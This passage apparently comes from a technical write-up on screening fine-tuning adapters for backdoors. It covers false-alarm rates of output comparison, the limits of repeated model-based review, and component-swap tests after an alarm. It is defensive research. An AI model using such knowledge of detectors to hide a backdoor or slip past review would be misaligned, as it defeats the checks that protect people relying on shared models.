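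If backdoored adapters are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a repository receives 10,000 adapters, ten of them backdoored, and output comparison performs as it did in Bulut's test. It would catch eight or nine of the ten and flag about 208 clean adapters, so about one alarm in 25 would be real.

Repeating the check would remove few of the false alarms. Bulut's reviewing model wrongly flagged seven ordinary clean full fine-tunes, and it flagged five of them again when it read the same summaries with a different description of the intended change. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence.

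### After an alarm

When swapping components, the recipient can measure the same behavior that first raised suspicion. For example, if the output comparison showed that the adapted model favors an unexpected host, the recipient can measure the probability of that host after each swap. Measuring the probability directly takes only a few forward passes per combination and avoids the noise of sampled answers.

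If an expert matrix triggers an alarm, that is a reason to include that expert in the swaps, along with matched random controls. For an attention-only adapter, the recipient can use routing replay instead.

A recipient who only needs to accept or reject an adapter can stop testing once the outputs show unacceptable behavior. Swaps are worth the extra work when the adapter is useful enough to repair.
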